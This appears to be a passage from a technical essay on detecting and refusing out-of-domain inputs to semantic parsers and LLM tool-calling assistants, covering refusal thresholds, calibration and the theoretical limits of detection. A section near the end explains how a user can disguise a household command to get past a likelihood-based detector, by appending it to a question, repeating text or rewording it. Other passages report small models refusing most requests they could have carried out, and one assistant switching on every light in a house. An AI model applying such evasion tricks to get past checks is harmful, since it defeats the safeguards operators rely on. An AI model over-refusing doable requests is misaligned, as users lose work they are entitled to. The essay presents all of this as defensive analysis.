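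When requests were paired with tools at random, the models made a wrong call in at most 0.16% of cases. When the details of the request fitted the tool's parameters, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%. With more matching details and parameters, it rose to as much as 90.4%. A further test checked whether the fit itself was responsible by replacing one parameter with another that the request did not mention. Wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B, although the tool was no less relevant than before.

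Liu and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning in these tests, and larger models may be less susceptible. But the finding applies naturally to semantic parsing. "What is the crime rate of France?" contains a place and a request for a number, which is exactly what the population relation needs, while "Switch on the lights!" contains nothing that any of the four relations in the sample prompt could use. If the same bias affects parsers, unrelated commands should be easy to detect and ontology gaps hard. Bacciu and colleagues found this pattern in the share of programs that ran.

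Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested an assistant that controls real devices in a house and an office. Of the 116 requests for immediate control, 39 were impossible because they named a device the site did not have, though in some cases the other site did. The prompt told the model to return an empty list for such requests and never to substitute another device. It gave the example of a request to turn off a television where there is none.

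These instructions worked for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5 acted on none of the impossible requests and handled 99.1% of all 116 requests correctly. Gemma4 E2B, a small model, acted on 87.2% of the impossible ones. Qwen3.5 4B rejected too many requests, returning an empty list for 72.7% of those it could have carried out. The smallest Qwen model returned an empty list every time, so it scored 100% on the impossible requests and 0% on the others.

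A grammar that allowed only the names of real devices would have prevented few of the wrong actions. Across all the models, the impossible requests led to 70 device commands, 53 of which named a device that existed at the site. For the other 17, the grammar would have made the model choose a real device unless it also permitted an empty list.

Sonnet 5 had a perfect record on impossible requests, but it mishandled one in a live trial in one of the buildings. Kasnesis and colleagues asked the assistant to turn on the living-room lights when the living-room door opened, but the site had no door sensor. When Sonnet 5 handled every step, the assistant switched on every light in the house. Two other configurations, which used smaller local models for some or all of the steps, replied that there was no sensor.

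## Setting the refusal threshold and handling refused inputs

A detector refuses an input when its score crosses a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much harm wrong answers and needless refusals do. In a flight-booking system, moving a passenger to the wrong flight is far worse than needlessly asking them to rephrase. In a quiz app, the two mistakes may be about equally annoying.

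### Weighing wrong answers against false refusals

Let p be the probability that the system's answer would be wrong, W the cost of a wrong answer and F the cost of a false refusal. Right answers and justified refusals cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of p × W, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Refusing is cheaper when p × W > (1 − p) × F, which gives the rule

`refuse if p > F / (W + F)`

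If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the system should refuse whenever p, the probability of a wrong answer, exceeds 1/10. For a question with p = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for answering and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for refusing, so the system should refuse. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. The expected loss for the same question is then 0.2 for answering and 0.8 for refusing, so the system should answer.

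Pattern recognition researchers have long studied the trade-off. Kamath and colleagues cite a 1957 paper on it by C. K. Chow, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites another he published in 1970.

The rule treats all wrong answers alike, including those caused by parser errors. About 11% of the runnable programs that Bacciu and colleagues' parser wrote for answerable questions were wrong. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and 1 for refusing a question the parser would have answered correctly, answering all these questions would give an average penalty of 0.99, and refusing them all would give 0.89. A system with that parser and those penalties is worth running only if a detector can pick out programs that are more reliable than average.

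The rule also needs a true probability, and neither a distance nor an average token probability is one. A builder can convert scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled examples, but the examples must include a realistic proportion of out-of-domain inputs. A builder without such inputs has to set the threshold another way.

### A threshold from in-domain data alone

In-domain data are enough to limit the share of good inputs that the system refuses:

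1. Collect n inputs that the system handles correctly and that neither the parser nor the detector trained on.
2. Choose the share α of good inputs that you are willing to refuse, such as 5%.
3. Sort the inputs by score, from least to most suspicious.
4. Take the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, and refuse anything above it.

With 500 inputs and an α of 5%, the position is 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, which rounds up to 476, so the threshold is the 476th score. If the next good input comes from the same traffic, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The system refuses it only if it falls in the last 25 places, so the chance of a false refusal is at most 25/501, just under 5%, regardless of the detector's quality.

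The 5% is an average over possible samples. For any one sample of 500, the actual rate will usually be between about 3% and 7%. A low α requires a lot of data. For example, an α of 0.2% requires at least 499 good inputs.

The guarantee holds only while the in-domain traffic stays the same. Suppose 90% of in-domain questions are simple lookups and 10% are comparisons, and the detector refuses 2% of the lookups and 32% of the comparisons. It then refuses 5% of in-domain questions overall. If comparisons grow to 30% of the traffic, the overall refusal rate rises to 11%, although the detector hasn't changed.

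Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured a similar effect on thresholds that limit the error rate among answers. When the mix of questions shifted, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using separate thresholds for groups of questions reduced this to zero for two models on one benchmark, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

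The procedure doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any out-of-domain inputs. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the 5% limit and catch 5% of household commands. Ferguson and colleagues set their thresholds in much the same way, and their detector lowered the parser's accuracy in three of eight domains.

Costs show what catch rate would justify the refusals. Let r be the share of out-of-domain inputs caught and π their share of the traffic. Leaving parser errors aside, the detector pays for itself if

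`r × π × W > α × (1 − π) × F`

Suppose 2% of inputs are out of domain (π) and the detector wrongly refuses 5% of in-domain inputs (α). If answering an out-of-domain input is nine times as bad as refusing an in-domain one, the detector is worth using only if it catches more than 27% of out-of-domain inputs (r). If the two errors are equally bad, r would have to exceed 245%, which is impossible, so no detector is worth using at that α.

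### Thresholds that limit wrong answers

A builder with labelled answers can limit the rate of wrong answers directly. Conformal risk control, a relative of the ranking method above, picks a threshold that keeps the chance of returning a wrong answer below a chosen level for questions like those in the labelled sample. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examined systems that count an SQL query as correct if it returns the expected table from one database, which a query with a different meaning can also do by chance. When the limit was set at 10%, two SQL experts judged the actual rate of wrong answers to be 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

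Stricter labels helped only partly. When Liu and colleagues required queries to agree on several databases, the experts still judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the accepted answers wrong. Such labeling errors can also affect a threshold set to limit false refusals. If the sample of "good" inputs includes wrong answers with suspicious scores, the threshold rises and the detector catches fewer bad inputs.

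### Calibrators tested on unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues found that a fixed confidence threshold works badly on a mix of in-domain and out-of-domain questions. At a confidence of 0.6, their question-answering model was right about 80% of the time on questions from its training dataset, SQuAD, and about 45% of the time on questions from elsewhere. If a wrong answer is as bad as refusing a question the model would have answered correctly, a system should answer the SQuAD questions at that confidence and refuse the others. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) reports the same weakness. For a model trained on SQuAD, the area under the curve of error rate against share of questions answered, where lower is better, rose from 6.71 to 46.73 on other datasets.

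Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a calibrator, to correct this. They used 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from one out-of-domain dataset. The table compares the calibrator with other methods on mixtures of SQuAD and a second out-of-domain dataset.

| Method | Share answered at 80% accuracy | Share answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 48.2% | 21.1% |
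| Confidence, with the foreign questions added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one foreign dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selection | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Out-of-domain questions were thus more useful for training the calibrator than for training the model, but the calibrator still fell short of most of the possible improvement. Its advantage over using the model's confidence alone nearly vanished when the test questions were all in-domain or all out-of-domain. Every out-of-domain question also had an answer in its passage, so the model could get some of them right (between 18% and 48%, depending on the dataset), whereas a semantic parser cannot correctly parse an out-of-domain command such as "Switch on the lights!"

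Later calibrators are language models trained on far more data, and they rank answers almost as well on new question sets as on familiar ones. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. When they held out five of the 20 benchmarks at a time, the AUROC for separating right from wrong responses averaged 0.875 on the held-out benchmarks and 0.877 on those used in training.

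A calibrator's probabilities transfer to new domains less well than its ranking of answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a calibrator trained on exam questions ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia. But its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right, was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the one trained on trivia. Refitting the probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. Hayes and colleagues found that adapting their calibrator to new models cut its error from 0.259 to 0.058 and took only about 100 labelled examples. A builder who wants to apply the cost rule should therefore label at least that many answers from the system's own traffic.

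Text-to-SQL results are less encouraging. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) trained four kinds of verifier to judge whether a query was correct. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had trained on and 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones. Larger verifiers and more varied training databases did not close the gap. GPT-4o scored 0.71 on the new databases with no training for the task. With one fixed database, the trained verifier was the better choice because it let the system answer 21% of questions at a target error rate of 20%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

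Mixing training sets is not a reliable fix either. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on both trivia and arithmetic were generally more robust, but the improvement was less consistent on subjects far from both.

The kind of negative example used in training also matters. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained to recognise whether a passage answers a question. One version learned from unanswerable questions paired with related passages, and the other from the same questions with the passage left blank. After identical calibration, the probes trained with related passages reached AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.934 on two models, compared with 0.923 and 0.904 for those trained with blank passages. Moving the threshold cannot close this gap, because it doesn't change how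 the probe ranks inputs. For a parser, this favours training on ontology gaps over artificial negatives that are too easy.

### Penalty scores in TrustSQL

The penalty for wrong answers can also determine which of two systems is better. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) introduced a text-to-SQL benchmark in which half the test questions have no valid query. A system earns 1 point for a correct query or for refusing an unanswerable question, and 0 for refusing an answerable one. It loses c points for a wrong query or for writing any query for an unanswerable question. The final score is the average, as a percentage. On answerable questions, c is W/F in the cost rule.

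The table shows how three of their systems performed on 952 questions about flights. All three used GPT-3.5 to write the SQL, and GPT-4o did the checking. The counts follow from the published scores.

| System | Correct queries | Wrong queries | Unanswerable questions refused | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question check only | 376 | 87 | 470 of 476 | 88.9 | −2.5 | about −8,600 |
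| Five sampled queries must agree | 164 | 24 | 466 of 476 | 66.2 | 41.0 | about −2,300 |
| Question check and SQL check | 43 | 3 | 476 of 476 | 54.5 | 51.4 | −245.5 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 476 of 476 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The question check alone does best up to a penalty of about 3.4, five-way agreement from there to about 5.3, and the system with both checks from there to about 14. Above that, refusing everything does best. A builder with equal penalties would choose the question check, and one with penalties of nine to one would choose both checks.

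However, the system with both checks correctly answered only 43 of the 476 answerable questions, so nearly all its points came from refusals. If 2% of the questions were unanswerable instead of half, five-way agreement would lead at a penalty of 9, with 9.4 points against 5.3. On another part of the benchmark, one detector let the system answer only one question. That answer was correct, so the system scored 50.1 under every penalty, and no other system beat that score at a penalty of 10. These models are now old, but the scoring rule still works for current ones if the tester sets the penalty and the share of unanswerable questions to match the intended use.

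### The order of the checks

A system can apply several checks in sequence, starting with those that cost least:

1. A gate compares the sentence with in-domain text before the parser runs. This takes very little time and saves the cost of parsing.
2. Execution adds no cost, because the system has to run the program anyway to get an answer.
3. Rules compare the program with the ontology. They need no training, and some of them never reject a correct program.
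4. A confidence threshold is cheap to compute but refuses some good inputs. A language model that judges the program can follow for doubtful cases, at the price of another model call.

Execution stopped about 93% of the commands in Bacciu and colleagues' test, but the fact that a program runs is not evidence that it is correct. In Richardson's test on SQL queries, whether a query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500. The parser's token probabilities scored 0.669, and GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.770. Combining GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score to 0.822, because the two made different mistakes. If programs can change something, such as a booking, the rules have to be applied before execution, because running a wrong program would already do the damage.

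False refusals add up when checks run in sequence. If the gate refuses 2% of good inputs and the confidence check refuses 3%, together they may refuse up to 5%, so a 5% limit on false refusals has to apply to the two checks combined.

A system can use an out-of-domain score to lower its confidence in an answer instead of using a separate yes-or-no gate. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's platform for building chatbots, which lowers the confidence of an intent according to how far the sentence is from the training examples. For instance, a confidence of 0.6 and a distance of 0.7 give a final score of 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18, just below the platform's default threshold of 0.2. Averaged over the paper's test sets, this method handled 84.7% of requests correctly, compared with 82.5% for a separate gate. The platform's language components have a combined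 limit of 10 milliseconds per request, which restricts the choice of method. The default threshold matters because few of the chatbot designers change it.

### What rules catch and what they leave

*Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* separates checks that prove a program wrong from checks that only raise a suspicion. GPT-4 writes a program, and if a check fails, it gets an explanation and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The paper treats these failures as certain:

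- The program has a syntax error.
- It uses a type, relation or entity that the knowledge base does not contain.
- It connects things of incompatible types, or gives a number or date in the wrong format.
- Its answer includes an entity that the question already named.

The last rule is less certain than the others. "Which countries border a neighbour of France?" can properly have France among its answers.

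A user might ask "Which book was illustrated by Quentin Blake?" when the knowledge base has a relation for writers but none for illustrators. The model first uses the writer relation in the wrong direction, and the type rule rejects the program. The model then reverses the relation. The new program passes because its symbols exist and its types fit, but it returns a book that Blake wrote. The rules can check that a program makes sense in the ontology, but they don't compare it with the question.

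To check a program, the paper uses a language model to translate it back into a question and judge whether that question means the same as the original. This check was right 93.6% of the time on about 100 examples. Treating an empty answer as a sign of error was right only 67.8% of the time, because the fact may be missing.

The checks were also removed one at a time, on 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions handled correctly fell from 62% to 10% without back-translation, and to 44% without the rules about the knowledge base. Removing the syntax check changed nothing. The sample is small, but this order of importance is plausible for a strong model, which makes few syntax errors and many substitutions.

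Repeatedly repairing programs could hide the evidence of a gap, so the system keeps the doubtful programs and accepts an answer only if enough of them agree on it. Using an ordinary vote instead, which picks the most common answer however little support it has, reduced correct handling of unanswerable questions to 36% but raised it from 46% to 52% for answerable ones. The whole procedure cost about $0.34 per question at the time, so it belongs at the end of the sequence.

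### Responses to a refused input

When the system can identify which part of a question it doesn't support, the most useful response is to name that part. A user who reads "I have no data on crime rates" knows that rephrasing won't help, whereas one who reads "I didn't understand" may try again. Producing this explanation requires more than a distance score, such as a language model that lists missing relations. If the detector's confidence is low, the message should be tentative, because a confident denial would mislead a user whose question was supported but worded unusually.

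A clarifying question suits an input with several possible meanings, or one that the system may have refused by mistake. It also changes the threshold. If the chance to rephrase makes a false refusal half as harmful, the limit at nine to one falls from 0.10 to 0.5/9.5, or about 0.05, so the system can be more cautious. Clarification does not help with "Switch on the lights!" Qian and colleagues note that offering a choice of supported intents sends fewer conversations to human staff, but the chatbot must not offer such a list for a request it cannot serve.

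The system can also pass the input on, for example by sending household commands to a home-control component, general questions to a search engine and difficult cases to a person. Businesses on IBM's platform measure the share of conversations that the chatbot does not hand to a human agent. If a business judges its chatbot by this share without checking the answers, the chatbot will look better when it refuses less. A component that receives forwarded inputs needs its own detector, especially if it can act on them.

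### Estimating the out-of-domain share from the log

A system that logs its refusals can show how much of its real traffic is out-of-domain. If R is the share of inputs refused, f the rate of false refusals and r the catch rate, then

`π = (R − f) / (r − f)`

Suppose the system refuses 670 of 10,000 inputs, with f at 5% and r at 90%. The formula then estimates that (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2% of inputs are out of domain. But if the detector catches only half of the out-of-domain inputs that people actually send, the share is 3.8%. Nobody knows the catch rate for kinds of request that were not in the test.

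Labelling a sample by hand avoids this assumption. If 54 of 200 randomly chosen refusals are out-of-domain, then about 180 of the 670 refusals are, or 1.8% of the traffic. This is a minimum, because the detector missed others. To estimate those, the builder also has to label a random sample of accepted inputs. If none of 500 is out-of-domain, the rate among accepted inputs is probably below 0.6%, which puts the total between about 1.8% and 2.4%.

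The builder can then put the measured share into the cost formula and reconsider the threshold. The labelled refusals also provide real out-of-domain examples for the next version of the detector, which is then no longer zero-shot for those kinds of request. If feedback arrives continuously, the system can adjust the threshold as it runs. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) kept the error rate near its target this way when the questions changed from general knowledge to medicine, though it lost some efficiency.

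## Where zero-shot detection fails

A detector built without out-of-domain examples depends on an assumption about what out-of-domain inputs look like. If users send inputs that break the assumption, the detector may do no better than chance, and more in-domain data or a better threshold may not help.

### A limit in principle

Suppose sentence embeddings have only two numbers, and in-domain questions form two clusters, one about countries centred on (−4, 0) and one about people centred on (4, 0). In each cluster, questions lie to the left, to the right and below the centre, but never above it. The detector measures an input's distance from the nearer centre and refuses the input if that distance is above a threshold, set so that 5% of in-domain questions are refused.

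Now suppose all out-of-domain inputs lie directly above the two centres, with the same distribution of distances as the in-domain questions. The detector refuses 5% of these too. Moving the threshold changes the refusal rate equally for both groups, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A detector based on the density of in-domain questions would catch these inputs, because no in-domain questions lie above the centres. But it too would fail if the out-of-domain inputs all lay to the left of the centres, with the same mix of densities as the in-domain questions, because it would then refuse equal shares of both classes.

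Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that any detector that scores one input at a time will fail to distinguish some other distribution of inputs from the in-domain one, even if its builder knows the in-domain distribution exactly. The proof requires that some different in-domain inputs get the same score. Shifting probability among those inputs changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. A detector that only accepts or refuses meets this requirement because it treats all accepted inputs alike. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that works well on other out-of-domain inputs.

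Zhang and colleagues also proved that no detector can be perfect if some inputs can be either in-domain or out-of-domain. This should rarely be true of the sentences given to a semantic parser, since the same sentence normally gets the same label. But an encoder may give an in-domain sentence and an out-of-domain sentence the same embedding, and a detector that uses only embeddings cannot tell them apart.

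Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what happens as a builder adds more and more in-domain examples. They call detection learnable if the detector's error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. This has to happen at a guaranteed rate for every permitted pair of in-domain and out-of-domain distributions. They proved the following:

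- If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable, because some pairs overlap. The only condition is that the training algorithm can choose between at least two ways of dividing inputs into accepted and refused.
- If the two distributions never overlap, detection is still not learnable under three conditions. For every input, some available rule must refuse it. The rules must have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can divide in every possible way. And there must be no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.
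- If the distributions never overlap and the rules come from fully connected neural networks, or from a threshold on such a network's softmax confidence, a suitable network makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Sentences of limited length are finite in number, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A guarantee about ever-larger training sets is therefore of little use for a detector trained on a few thousand questions. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, later proved impossibility theorems in a version of the theory that fits commonly used evaluation measures.

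### Assumptions that make detection possible

Most users do not choose their words to evade a detector, so the worst cases in these theorems may be rare in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make detection learnable. They found that it is not enough for in-domain and out-of-domain inputs not to overlap, even if the algorithm can use as many examples as it needs and choose any rule. Detection does become learnable if every out-of-domain input is farther than some known distance τ from every possible in-domain input.

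The method accepts an input only if the training examples and the assumption together show that it cannot be out-of-domain. If there is a gap of τ between in-domain and out-of-domain inputs, the method accepts everything within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with a fixed threshold. The builder can set the number of examples in advance if the in-domain inputs occupy a region of limited size. Detection is also possible without a gap if the two distributions do not overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of one of them changes.

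A gap between supported questions and household commands is plausible, but it is much less plausible for a question about crime rates, which is close to supported questions about population. Separating those two would require a τ so small that it would also exclude many rewordings of supported questions. Fang and colleagues similarly concluded that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when the classes are clearly different, but may not be when they are similar.

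Each family of detectors makes its own assumption:

| Detector | Assumption about inputs it should refuse | Input that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The program will not run | A question for which a similar relation gives a runnable program |
| Parser confidence | The parser will be unsure of its program | A question that fits a familiar pattern |
| Distance between embeddings | The sentence is far from all in-domain sentences | A supported question with one relation swapped |
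| Likelihood ratio | The sentence is closer to ordinary language than to in-domain text | Garbled or misspelled text |
| Network trained on ontology gaps | The parser's signals resemble those for the training gaps | A command that produces other signals |
| Prompted language model | The description of the task and ontology makes the problem recognisable | A request whose details fit an unsuitable relation or tool |

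A more accurate model of in-domain inputs does not remove the need for such an assumption. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this with numbers instead of sentences. The in-domain and out-of-domain numbers follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-domain numbers assigns low likelihood to values far from 0 in either direction, although nearly all the out-of-domain numbers are positive. Its likelihood therefore has an AUROC of only 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, assigns lower likelihood to larger numbers across the range of the data and has an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions.

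Small errors in a model can also make likelihood fail as a detection score. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a million in-domain items are equally likely, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to 10,000 out-of-domain items. Each out-of-domain item then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 of each in-domain item. Likelihood would therefore rank every out-of-domain item above every in-domain item, even though the model would generate in-domain items 99% of the time.

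### Unfamiliar and inexpressible inputs

Distance and likelihood measure how unlike the training data an input is, while the builder of a parser needs to know whether the ontology can express it. An input can have either property without the other:

| | The ontology can express it | The ontology cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "What is the capital of France?" | "What is the crime rate of France?" |
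| Unfamiliar wording | "gimme the city france is run from" | "Switch on the lights!" |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar wording would accept the top row and refuse the bottom row, so it would misjudge the crime-rate question and the oddly phrased one. Suppose 1,000 inputs include 900 ordinary supported questions, 60 oddly phrased ones, 30 familiar-sounding questions with a missing relation and 10 household commands. The detector would refuse 70 inputs, only 10 of them correctly, and would accept 30 of the 40 it should refuse. It would still get a perfect score on a test that compares ordinary questions with household commands.

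The question about Columbus and Covid is a real example of familiar wording with a missing relation. Bacciu and colleagues also counted the unnecessary symbols in each wrong program. Those with only one or two were the hardest to detect, and the best network missed at least 30% of them.

Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch has no simple fix. Distance methods detect unusual features (values in a late layer of the network), and confidence methods detect uncertainty about which known label to assign, but a new kind of input may produce neither. Most of their evidence comes from images. In one experiment, a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. Mahalanobis distance then separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. A parser that never needed to distinguish crime rates from other statistics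 might have the same problem, although its pre-training on general text may help.

To measure how much information the features lacked, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both in-domain and out-of-domain images, although a zero-shot detector must be built without out-of-domain data. On a difficult set, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect, even with features from a large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might have reduced it. Selecting the most useful features for a given out-of-domain set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but those features worked worse on other sets.

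Common remedies had similar limits in tests. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as training examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Similarly, the parser's reject symbol worked only for familiar gaps. Another experiment estimated a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, which is also the aim of Monte Carlo dropout. As the in-domain training set grew, this uncertainty fell and detection got worse.

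Their one language experiment used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Thresholds on its confidence scores that accepted 95% of in-domain examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from one other dataset and more than 92% from another. The first dataset poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many examples correctly, and accepting those would not be a mistake. The second pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, so its results are better evidence of a failure.

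### Different blind spots for likelihood and confidence

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tests two detection scores, GPT-2 likelihood averaged per token and the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier, on semantic shift (new classes) and background shift (a new source or style). The table gives the AUROC for four of the paper's 14 dataset pairs.

| In-domain text | Out-of-domain text | Shift | Likelihood | Confidence |
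|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | Other news categories | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopaedia categories | Other encyclopaedia categories | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Long film reviews | Business reviews | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |

Confidence detected out-of-domain inputs better on both semantic pairs, and likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Background changes can have little effect on a sentiment classifier's confidence because the classifier relies on words such as "best", which express approval whether the review is about a film or a restaurant. Likelihood depends on every word, so a change of topic or style affects it strongly even when the classifier's task stays the same.

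A high AUROC under background shift can be undesirable. The classifier trained on short film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. The likelihood detector, which had an AUROC of 0.987, would therefore reject many business reviews even though the classifier handles them as well as film reviews.

The confidence threshold of Bacciu and colleagues caught almost no ontology gaps, even though a missing relation is a semantic shift and the results above seem to favour confidence for detecting such shifts. One possible reason is that a parser's confidence is averaged over a whole program, whereas a classifier's applies to a single choice. The results above also provide little evidence about household commands, because the paper reporting those results leaves out inputs meant for a different task, on the grounds that users usually know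 what a system is for.

### Embeddings and subtle errors in generated answers

Embeddings have a similar weakness when used to check whether a generated answer agrees with its source documents. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) scored answers using both their similarity to the documents and an older language model's estimate of whether the documents support them. Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers.

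| Test set | Source of the false answers | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

The WikiBio figure is imprecise because only about 19 of the 238 texts were faithful. The contrast between the first two rows is more informative. A swapped answer has little to do with the document, while ChatGPT's false answers kept the document's topic and style and changed only a detail. When asked to judge HaluEval answers, GPT-4o-mini caught only 67% of the false ones but wrongly flagged just 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha estimates that the similarity scores, if set to catch the same share of false answers, would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful ones.

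These results do not measure zero-shot out-of-domain detection, because they concern answers rather than user inputs and the thresholds were set with examples of false answers. They still add evidence that embeddings will miss ontology gaps, because questions that fall in those gaps also tend to share a topic and style with supported questions.

### One dataset and one small parser

The evidence that a detector trained on ontology gaps can catch some commands comes from a single combination of KQA Pro questions, TOPv2 commands and a base-sized BART parser. Bacciu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no other ontology, formal language or parser design. The scores on commands also varied widely between training runs. A larger parser might improve detection by representing commands more distinctly, or worsen it by writing runnable programs for more of them. LatentRefusal uses larger and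 newer models, but its probe needs retraining for each deployment, so its scores don't show how a larger parser would affect a detector trained on ontology gaps.

### Mixed and disguised requests

A score averaged over a whole sentence can hide an out-of-domain part, just as averaging hides a low-confidence token in a program. For example, it can hide the command in "What is the capital of France, and turn on the lights" because the rest is a valid question. The test by Bacciu and colleagues did not include such mixtures.

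Suppose a language model gives each of the six words of the question a probability of 0.2 and each of the five words of "and turn on the lights" a probability of 0.1. A detector that refuses any input with a geometric mean below 0.12 would refuse the command alone. The combined sentence has a mean of

`(0.2⁶ × 0.1⁵)^(1/11) = 0.146`

so the detector accepts it. Scoring each clause separately would avoid this, but it gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. With a false-refusal rate of 5% per clause, and independent errors, it would refuse about 14% of valid sentences with three clauses.

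A user can also deliberately disguise a command by including the question about France twice. The language model can predict the second copy from the first and might give each of its words a probability of 0.9. The geometric mean then rises to 0.28, higher than the 0.2 of the question alone, so the input containing the command looks less suspicious than an ordinary question.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, adding "and true is true" once to in-domain examples gave the likelihood detector an AUROC of 0.424, slightly worse than chance. Adding it five times reduced the AUROC to 0.196, meaning that in most pairs the detector scored the altered text as less anomalous than the normal text. The confidence detector was near chance at 0.516. The paper warns that repetition could be used to attack detectors based on language models.

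A disguised command can also sound more natural. "How bright would the lights in Paris be after you switched them on?" has the form of a factual question and names a known city. The argument that real inputs are not arbitrary doesn't apply to someone who keeps rewording a request until the system accepts it, because that person is searching for inputs the system wrongly accepts. The safest protection is to restrict what programs can do. If they can only read public facts, the disguised command may produce a wrong answer but cannot switch anything on.

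Some valid inputs make sense only in context. "And Germany?" is a supported question if the user has just asked for the capital of France, but a detector that scores it alone has little evidence that it is in-domain. Lang and colleagues note that detectors for dialogue need to take earlier turns into account.

### Other languages

A French translation of "What is the capital of France?" needs the same program as the English question, so it is in domain. A detector that stores only English questions may still reject it, especially if its encoder was trained mostly on English. If the parser cannot parse French, rejecting the question is sensible, but the system should tell the user which languages it supports instead of saying it has no data on capitals.

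Bacciu and colleagues ran no multilingual tests. LatentRefusal did well on Chinese business questions, but its probe was trained on that dataset, so the result does not show whether a detector built for one language works in another. A builder can check this by translating the same supported questions, ontology-gap questions and commands into each language and comparing refusal rates. The parser also needs testing in each language, because accepting a French question does not help if the parser then produces the wrong query.

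### Ontologies that change

An ontology can change after the detector is built, and this may change the correct label for a question. If a team removes the population relation, "What is the population of France?" becomes an ontology gap, but a nearest-neighbour detector may still have that exact question stored and give it a distance of zero. Deleting the stored population questions helps only partly, because a stored question about France's capital is still close. If the team instead adds a relation for crime rates, a detector trained to refuse questions about crime may keep refusing them after the parser has learned to answer them.

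The work needed after a change depends on the detector. A network that uses the parser's activations and confidence scores probably needs retraining whenever the parser is retrained, because those signals change. A distance detector needs new example questions and a new threshold. A prompted language model needs only the new list of relations, but the models that Lin and colleagues tested missed about two-fifths of the gaps created by removing part of a schema.

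Lang and colleagues name systems that keep learning new tasks as an open research problem. They suggest that people label some refused inputs and that the system learn from them without full retraining, but they report no measurements. Meanwhile, a builder can keep a labelled test set that records which relations each question needs. When the ontology changes, a script can relabel the affected questions, and rerunning the test will show whether the detector still accepts and refuses the right ones.
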